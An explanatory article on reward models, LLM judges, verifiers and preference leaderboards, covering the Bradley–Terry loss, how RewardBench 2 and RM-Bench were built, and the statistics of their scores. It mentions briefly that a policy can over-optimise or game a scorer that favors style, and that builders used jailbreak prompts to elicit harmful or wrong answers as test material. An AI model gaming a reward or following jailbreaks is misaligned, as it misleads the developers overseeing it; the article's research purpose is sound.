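# Evaluating Reward Models and Human Preference Rankings of Language Model Outputs

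## What reward models, verifiers and preference votes are used for

A large language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and most prompts have no answer key. Developers still have to decide which answers are better, both while training a model and when it is in use. Buyers have to choose between whole models. Two kinds of tools help with these decisions. Reward models and verifiers are programs that score individual answers. Preference platforms show people pairs of answers from different models and use their votes to rank the models. The best-known platform is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena before taking its current name.

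A language model might give two answers to the prompt "How many days are there from 1 March to 1 May?" The first is short and adds 31 days for March and 30 for April to get 61. The second is longer and friendlier, but counts 30 days for each month and gets 60. There are three ways to judge which is better. A person can read both and vote. A reward model, a model trained to score the quality of an answer to a prompt, can give them, say, 2.0 and 1.0. A verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer or a step of reasoning is correct, can compare each total with the known result and pass only the first.

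Preference votes, reward models and verifiers can disagree. A voter who does not count the days may well pick the friendly answer, and a reward model trained on many such votes will tend to score friendly answers higher too. A verifier that checks the total is unaffected by tone, but it is useless for a prompt that asks for a wedding toast.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually built from an ordinary language model. Developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train the model on preference pairs, each of which is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The pairs don't include a correct number for either answer, so the method needs a formula that connects numbers to choices.

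That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the difference between two strengths into the chance that one beats the other. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0 the chance is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The training loss for one pair is

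loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss for each pair is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the person's actual choice. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the voter chose the correct answer about the number of days in March, the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the voter chose the friendly wrong answer, the gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The formula doesn't include which answer is correct, so training then pushes the scores towards the wrong one, almost three times as strongly.

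*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This made labelling efficient, because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. But pairs from the same prompt are so similar that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so the team instead handled all the pairs from a prompt as one unit.

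The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a raw score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

### Kinds of scorer

Reward models, LLM judges and verifiers all score answers. They differ in the form of the score and in where the scoring standard comes from.

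A scalar reward model outputs only a number. It is quick but gives no reasons, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) links this opacity to a shift in research towards reward models that produce text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls these generative reward models. A program extracts the score from their text. The most common kind is the LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade answers in words. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a typical prompt instructing the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the answers, explain its view briefly, and end with a fixed code for the winner or a tie.

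It is unclear whether generative or scalar reward models predict better. Lambert writes that generative ones tend to trail scalar ones on benchmarks. But *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 scorers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge, came first with 77.2 points. The best purpose-trained reward model scored 76.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, also prompted as a judge, scored 64.9. These figures suggest that the choice of judge matters more than the choice between judges and scalar models. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has since dropped scalar reward models from its training. For tasks that have no simple check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the model being trained as a generative reward model, which grades with a rubric, a list of written criteria.

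Some verifiers involve no learning. Unit tests run a generated program on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Answer matching compares a final number or formula with a stored solution. A proof checker such as Lean checks a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows logically. *DCRL* (2026) cites CodeRL, from 2022, which trained a code-writing model on unit-test results, and DeepSeekMath, from 2024, which used answer matching. Rule-based verifiers are reliable only for what they check, so a program can pass every test and still crash on an input the tests didn't include.

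When no rule can check an answer, developers train a verifier. A learned outcome verifier, usually called an outcome reward model in the literature, estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It learns from single answers labelled correct or incorrect, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. In the design that Lambert treats as standard, the model estimates this probability after every token (a word or piece of a word), and training pulls all the estimates towards the answer's single label.

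A learned process verifier, or process reward model, is trained on labels for each step of the reasoning. Suppose a third answer about the calendar gives March 30 days and April 31, and so reaches the correct total of 61. An outcome verifier should pass this answer, but a process verifier should flag both steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) builds both kinds of verifier as text generators. Given a problem and a solution, the outcome version writes only yes or no, while the process version writes a verdict on each step and then a yes or no on the whole solution.

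### What developers and buyers do with the scores

The simplest use leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), using an LLM verifier to select answers raised the share of problems solved on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 71.5% to 90.0%. An LLM judge that graded each answer separately, on half the verification budget, reached 83.3%. On SWE-Bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, the verifier raised the share solved from 23.5% to 33.0%. On TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, using the verifier to choose among nine possible actions at each step raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. The gains are limited because a scorer cannot select a good answer that the model never produced.

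Developers also use scores to change a model through training. The policy model is the language model whose outputs a scorer rates, or which developers train on the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a policy model to raise the score a reward model gives it. Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written, then training the reward model, then optimising the policy model against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point, which guards against over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to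 those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal, but it trains the policy model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This training makes each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Replacing the reward model with a verifier turns the procedure into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code. Lambert's *RLHF Book* calls this the newest type of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points to rubrics as a third source of reward. An LLM judge marks the answer on each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one number. Rubrics widen the range of tasks but make the reward depend heavily on the judge.

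Scorers also filter training data. In rejection sampling, as Malik and colleagues describe it, developers sample several answers to each prompt, rank them with a reward model and build a training set from the best. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applied a rubric-based scorer to the work of coding agents, where checking the end result does not show how the agent reached it. Training on the selected examples improved results on the test set, and the scorer did not need expert programming skill.

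Scores from a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss have no fixed zero point. The loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged. For filtering, it is therefore safer to keep the best answer to each prompt than to keep every answer above some cut-off.

Reward-model scores also have more modest uses. Ouyang and colleagues used them to choose among versions of their fine-tuned model. Two of them also held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text for prompting GPT-3, and they picked the winner by reward-model score.

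Human preference votes serve a different group, people who must choose between finished models. On Arena, a user types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Each such comparison is called a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for comparisons rather than grades because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard and easy to ask them which of two answers they prefer.

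The results are published as a table of scores. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the overall list with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes. The two-point gap is within the margins of error, so for a buyer the models are effectively tied.

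Laboratories also pay to use the votes. In September 2025, LMArena announced a commercial evaluation service for businesses, model laboratories and developers. Its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June.

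### Testing the scorer and ranking the language model

To test a reward model, a benchmark's builders fix the prompts and answers in advance, decide which answers are better, and count how often the reward model agrees. When each prompt has two answers, the result is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. A preference platform uses people's votes to rank the language models that write the answers.

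Reward models and Arena are easy to confuse because both have leaderboards and use the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model gives a score, r, to one answer to one prompt. Arena's operators use the votes to estimate a single strength for each language model across all its battles.

One language model can appear on both kinds of leaderboard, as a judge on one and a writer on the other, and skill in one role does not guarantee skill in the other. In tests by Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7 as a judge, nearly ten points below the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular if an LLM judge supplies the reward in training and a judge from the same family then measures the improvement. It recommends using an unrelated judge, held-out human ratings, or a task with a checkable answer.

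Both kinds of leaderboard are based on judgements of pairs of responses, and people disagree about which response is better. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of these contractors predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, almost as often as the contractors agreed with one another. The remaining 30% therefore reflects disagreement among contractors as well as model error. Benchmarks that label answers by correctness avoid part of this problem, but only for prompts that have a correct answer.

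Random noise also doesn't explain all disagreement. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score: they drift over time, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and combine many qualities into one number. Circular preferences are the clearest case. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths are all equal, so the formula predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is 60–40 each time.

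The instructions given to labellers can frame their judgements. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both instructions could choose an answer at one stage and reject it at the other.

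## Building a test set for reward models and reading the score

Each item in a test set for reward models has a prompt, two or more answers and a label marking the best answer. A reward model passes the item if it gives that answer the highest score. Such tests are attractive mainly because they take little compute. Running RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, whereas trying the same model in RLHF takes a full training run.

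*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, set the pattern. It has 2,985 preference pairs: 358 from ordinary chat, 456 from chat with misleading answers, 740 on safety and 1,431 on mathematics and code. The overall score also averages in results on about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets, at half weight, partly because that data was noisy. Guessing would score 50%, and the best of the more than 80 models tested, ArmoRM, scored 89.0.

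RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., released in 2025 and published at ICLR 2026) has 1,865 items in six domains. In five of them, each item has one correct answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has its own scoring rule.

| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | Rejected answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Chatbot users | Natural and planted factual errors | Agreement of two LLM judges |
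| Precise instruction following | 160 | Chatbot users, plus an added constraint | Answers that break the constraint | A program |
| Math | 183 | Chatbot users | Natural wrong answers | Majority vote among model answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing collection | Answers that comply when they should not | An LLM judge with rubrics, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | Chatbot users | Answers to a slightly different prompt | The way the answers were made |
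| Ties | 102 | The benchmark's builders | Wrong answers beside many right ones | A person |

### Where the prompts come from

The quickest way to get prompts is to take them from existing tests. RewardBench got most of its prompts this way. Its chat prompts come from the chatbot tests AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and its programming tasks come from HumanEvalPack, a set of correct and buggy programs. Reuse saves a lot of work, because these collections often include answers and ratings too.

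Reusing public prompts risks contamination, where a score rises because a model or its developers have already seen the test material. The obvious case is a reward model that trained on the same prompts. Contamination can also mislead researchers who check whether a benchmark predicts the quality of the policy model that comes out of training. Suppose the benchmark and the policy model's evaluation both use problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A reward model that has memorised MATH answers will do well on the benchmark and will also pick good MATH answers for the policy model. The two scores will agree, but they won't show how the reward model handles new problems. Malik and colleagues raise this objection to Preference Proxy Evaluations, a rival benchmark that draws half its material from five widely used tests.

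Contamination can also spread between benchmarks. M-RewardBench, a multilingual test, and RM-Bench, which varies the style and length of answers, both start from RewardBench's pool of prompts. A reward model trained on these prompts has an advantage on all three benchmarks.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used unreleased conversations from WildChat, a project that records, with consent, what people type into a chatbot. Classifiers sorted the prompts by quality and topic, and a decontamination program compared them with twenty common tests to rule out overlap. The team then cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865 by hand. About 70% of the final items use unseen prompts from real users. Unseen prompts take more work because nobody has answered or labelled them yet. After publication, they can no longer be assumed unseen, because any later reward model may have trained on them.

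### Where the answers come from

A test's difficulty depends on its rejected answers. RewardBench's easiest chat items pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and almost any reward model can tell the two apart. In many of its hard chat items, the rejected answer is a polished response to a slightly different prompt. One reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 97.8% on the ordinary chat section but 50.7% on the hard one, about the same as random guessing.

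Test set builders can collect errors that models make naturally or instruct models to make them. For part of the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues instructed models to include subtle factual errors. This method can produce as many errors as needed, but reward models were good at spotting them. The hardest items were those whose rejected answers all contained natural errors. There were too few of these to fill the domain, so the builders mixed the two kinds, with planted errors in a little over half the items. In one item on the formats of cricket, a rejected answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches.

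The Focus domain relies entirely on planting. A language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and the answers to the rewritten prompt become the rejected ones. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss the later effects on diplomacy, the environment and American public opinion. They read well but do not answer the question. The method takes little effort, but the items may have become too easy, since the best overall scorer in the 2026 results gets 98.4% of them right.

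Natural errors can also be scarce. Most recent models correctly refuse dangerous requests, so for the Safety domain the builders had to add small and deliberately permissive models, and use jailbreak prompts to get bad answers from others.

The model that wrote an answer also matters, because reward models slightly favor text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu. A test whose correct answers all came from Llama would therefore inflate the scores of Llama-based reward models. Drawing answers from 20 models reduces this risk.

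For precise instruction following, however, the builders took all four answers to a prompt from the same model. If the answers came from different models, an excellent one might break the constraint while a poor one met it, and there is no general rule for which should win. Answers from one model are about equal in quality, so the main thing left to judge is whether each one meets the constraint.

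### Who or what decides the better answer

Human votes are the closest match to what a reward model in RLHF is supposed to learn. But people disagree, which limits the score any model can reach. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older human-labelled test sets at 60–70%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

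If two labellers agree on 63% of pairs, the ceiling on a scorer's agreement with a labeller lies between 63% and about 75%, depending on how opinion splits on each pair. The ceiling is 63% if people agree completely on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. It is about 75% if every pair splits people about 75 to 25, and a scorer would reach it by always picking the majority's favourite. The leading purpose-trained models in RewardBench scored between 71% and 75% on the older datasets, so they may have had little left to gain there.

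Wrong labels also squeeze scorers together. Suppose a share e of the pairs has the wrong label, and these errors are unrelated to the scorer's own mistakes. A scorer that truly picks the better answer with probability a will then have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

When 10% of labels are wrong, scorers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% have measured accuracies of 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and a perfect scorer gets only 90%.

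Malik and colleagues looked for prompts where one answer is better for a checkable reason, instead of using votes. The cleanest check is a program. In the instruction-following domain, they added a constraint to a user's question, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a short program tested whether each answer obeyed it. The label is reliable but covers only the constraint, so they also checked by hand that obeying it had not spoiled the answer. They removed some of the strictest constraints, such as one that made each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

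The Math prompts came from users, so they had no answer key. To make one, the builders sampled five answers from each of several strong models and took the most common result as correct. A small Llama model then compared every answer with that result. This method still made errors when answers differed in rounding or units, so the builders checked all the items by hand, which may be one reason there are only 183. In one, the user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute scalene, and the rejected answers call it obtuse.

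For Factuality, the builders used two LLM judges. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the builders assembled items from the two groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each item. The builders discarded about 30% of the items because the judges disagreed. Filtering by agreement is inexpensive and works on a large scale, but it probably removed many of the hardest items, and it leaves in errors that both judges make.

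Safety needed a written standard because reasonable people differ about what a model should refuse. GPT-4o applied a separate rubric to each category of request, and people verified every item. The builders also left out contested categories, such as requests for an opinion on subjective matters. For Focus, they confirmed that their method of altering prompts worked and relied on it instead of checking individual answers.

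### How many rejected answers each item has

Pairing each preferred answer with three rejected answers instead of one lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%, which leaves more room to tell weak scorers from random ones. Choosing among four answers is also closer to best-of-N sampling.

The same scorer is less accurate when it must pick the correct answer from four than when it compares pairs. If it won each comparison 70% of the time and the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct answer above all three rejected answers only 34% of the time (0.7³). Real comparisons are not independent. A correct answer with an unusually low score tends to lose to several others at once, so failures cluster and accuracy falls less than this calculation predicts. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same answers, and the best results were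 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on four answers.

Larger groups take more work to build and score. The builder has to find three wrong answers to every prompt, which is hard when most models answer correctly. Long responses can also be a problem. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test for scorers of long research reports, has 160 pairs, 138 triplets, and some groups of four. Most open-weight models cannot take in more than two such reports at once, so only proprietary models could judge the larger groups.

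### The Ties score and the overall average

Some prompts have many equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. The Ties domain tests whether a scorer ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and scores the correct ones about equally. In the invented example below, both scorers get the order right.

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
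|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Green | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Indigo | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The domain score is a weighted combination of two parts. The first is accuracy, which requires the lowest-scoring correct answer to score higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. Both scorers pass. The second part checks whether the gap between those two answers is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Scorer A passes, with a gap of 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 and a spread of 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8. Scorer B fails, with a gap of 0.3 and a spread of 3.5.

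The size of the margins matters in RLHF. A policy model trained on scorer B would gain 0.3 by changing "brown" to "indigo" and 3.5 by changing "indigo" to "red". It would learn to say "red" every time, and whether the answer was correct would have little influence.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally whatever its size. LLM judges do not automatically give a number, so Malik and colleagues tried two prompts. One shows the judge all four answers and asks it to pick the best, and the other asks it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Judges often give several answers the same rating, so a correct answer that ties with one other for the top rating earns half a point. Each judge's published score is the better of its two results, which is slightly generous to judges.

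### What the scores have shown

Models that led RewardBench score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scores 95.0 on the first version, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and 76.5 on the second. The extra rejected answers in RewardBench 2 can explain only part of this drop. If a model ranks a given rejected answer above the correct one 5% of the time, it ranks at least one of three rejected answers above the correct one at most 15% of the time. The change in format could therefore lower a score of 95 by at most 10 points. The rest of the drop must come from harder items or from an inflated score on the first version.

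There is some evidence that scores on the first version are inflated. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, whose scores on the two versions rose and fell together. In a group of 17 that they studied further, the correlation was 0.97. It was weaker among reward models from other developers, which suggests that some of those developers had tuned their models to the first version. This is only a hint, because the group of 17 included some deliberately bad models, with scores on RewardBench 2 as low as 6, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easy to get. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF, which is another reason for suspicion.

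The ICLR version has newer results than the 2025 figures, in which the best score was 77.2. Four of its entries show how much the profiles differ.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
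| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

A small scalar reward model from the Chinese company Skywork ranks first. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still the better choice for a team that mainly needs to score mathematics, where it is twelve points ahead.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher average of 85.0. Its judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, scores 81.1 with an ordinary prompt. It reached 85.0 when given a folder of rubrics, checklists and checking programs, with instructions on when to open each. Pasting the same kind of material into the prompt lowered the score to 77.7, so the gain came from using the material selectively. Adding resources prepared for individual items, such as reference answers, raised the score to 86.0, but only the 85.0 is comparable with other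 scorers' results because they had no such help.

Averages can hide large trade-offs. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scores 81.9 on instruction following and 72.4 on safety, while a Skywork reward model scores 64.1 and 96.7. The Skywork developers had trained on preference data made for safety.

Malik and colleagues found similar effects of training data when they trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two datasets. The model trained on the Tulu preference data scored 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while the one trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9 and 93.7. For mathematics, the starting model mattered more. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 71.6, while one built on a Llama model ten times as large scored 69.9.

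### How much of a difference is luck

A benchmark is a sample of all the prompts it might have contained, and a scorer can be lucky with the sample. If a scorer's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The instruction-following domain has 160 items, and many reward models score around 40% on it. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/160), or 7.6 points either way. A scorer at 40% and another at 46% may well be equally good.

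For the average of six domains, the variances of the domains add up and the result is divided by 36:

standard error = (1/6) × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ).

INF-ORM's domain scores give a standard error of 1.1 points and a margin of error of about 2.2 points, if each Ties item counts as pass or fail. Instruction following and Ties hold only 14% of the items but contribute about 60% of the variance, because small domains get the same weight as large ones.

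The leading scores in the 2025 results ranged from 75.8 to 77.2, a difference of 1.4 points. The margin of error for the difference between two separately measured scores is larger than for either score alone, about 3.1 points here. So the 2025 results did not clearly separate the leaders, and the 0.9-point difference between *Skill-RM* and the Skywork model is also too small to clearly separate them.

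But two scorers on one benchmark are tested on the same items, so we can compare them more precisely. Suppose scorer A gets 770 of 1,000 items right and scorer B gets 750.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 710 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 190 |

Hard items are hard for both scorers, and easy items are easy for both. The 900 items on which they have the same result tell us nothing about which is better. Only the other 100 matter, and A wins 60 of them. If b and c are the numbers of items that only A and only B get right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

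√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

This gives a margin of just under 2.0 points, so A's lead of 2.0 points is slightly larger than the margin. The margin would have been 3.7 points if the scorers had been tested on separate samples of items, or 2.9 points if they had disagreed on 220 items instead of 100. In either case, A's lead would have been smaller than the margin.

The calculation requires the results on every item, which leaderboards usually omit. A Stanford database now provides them for Malik and colleagues' benchmark, covering 188 scorers and 1,824 items.

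Using only part of a benchmark increases the margin of error. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 items from each of the other domains for tuning its judges. This is a reasonable way to avoid tuning on the test items, but it leaves only 60 instruction-following items, so the margin of error at 40% accuracy grows to about 12 points. The paper's averages also can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

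Scores can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7 in the 2025 version of the results, well below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the ICLR version, Pro scores 79.5 and Flash 77.7. Pro's twelve-point change is far too large to be sampling error. The most likely cause is a difference in how the builders prompted the judge or read its replies, so the earlier ranking of the two models was probably wrong.

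### What newer benchmarks add

In July 2025 a Skywork reward model closely related to the one in the table beat its rivals on all six public benchmarks its developers tried. The blogger zhilin123 wondered in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* whether reward modelling was now "an essentially solved problem". Newer tests suggest it is not, mainly because they cover things the older ones left out.

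Some benchmarks widen the range of prompts. RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios and includes both pairs and larger groups of answers. Its prompts come from the public part of WildChat and its labels come from LLM judges, so it is more varied than RewardBench 2, but its labels are less certain to be correct. M-RewardBench tests whether a reward model that works in English also works in other languages.

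*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench, a test of which qualities a reward model has learned to represent. Preference pairs can't show this, because when the chosen answer is both more correct and shorter, a reward model may have preferred it for either reason. Huo and colleagues therefore froze the reward model and trained a small classifier to predict one quality of an answer, using only the internal representation from which the model computes its score. They did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples each.

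The best reward model averaged 79.6% on the version with two classes per quality and 67.0% on a harder version with three. UltraRM-13B scored 90.9% on coherence but only 54.5% on harmlessness, hardly better than guessing. However, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model with no reward training, averaged 75.2%, so much of the information is evidently present before reward training. A classifier's success also does not prove that the reward model uses this information in its score.

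RMGAP, from May 2026, accounts for differences in what people want from an answer. For each prompt taken from existing tests, language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model reads all four and writes a new prompt for each, so that only that answer fits. In an item on the meaning of armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether the ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

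Under this design, a scorer with one fixed idea of a good answer would choose the same answer every time and be right for one prompt in four. The best of 24 scorers reached 49.3%, and the Skywork model that leads the RewardBench 2 table got only 68% of pairs right. Qwen2.5-7B, grading each answer separately, scored 20%, which is worse than guessing, probably because it gave many answers the same mark and Zhou and Li count a tie as a failure. RMGAP's weak point is its labels, because language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random 20% of the items.

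*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) covers only legal work, with 1,331 pairs of answers in Chinese to tasks ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators first wrote a rubric for each task, and a program or a proprietary model then scored answers from about 30 models against it. The team paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10% and kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed with the automatic choice. A blind recheck of 5% of the pairs found around 80% agreement.

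General-purpose language models did best. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9%, while the best purpose-trained reward model scored 78.3% and the leader on RewardBench 2 only 70.9%. A high score on a general benchmark therefore seems to be a poor predictor of performance on specialised work. Skill at legal tasks doesn't seem to be enough either, since LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 74.7%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised Claude's score to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%.

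Some categories are too small to give precise results. The legal writing section has 124 pairs, so Claude's 82.7% there has a margin of error of almost 7 points. The chosen answers are also a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and almost twice as long in the section on legal decisions, so a scorer that favored longer answers would probably do better than chance without any legal knowledge.

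## Testing whether style, wording and order sway the scorer

Researchers can test whether a scorer recognizes good answers or merely favors long ones by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the rest of the content fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Pairwise accuracy alone can't show this.

### A small error in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

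RM-Bench has 1,327 items built on this idea. For the 129 chat items, GPT-4o answered factual prompts, then a jailbreak prompt made it insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For the 529 mathematics and 228 programming items, the team sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, as checked against stored solutions or unit tests. The 441 safety items consist of 284 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 157 that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

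GPT-4o wrote both answers to each prompt, except for harmful requests, where it wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies.

Each answer comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual output, which is detailed and uses Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per item.

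| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A scorer that ignored style would be equally accurate in all nine cells. One that relied only on style and always favored the more elaborate answer would get 100% on the easy cells, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. The difference between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures how strongly style influences the scorer.

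| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |

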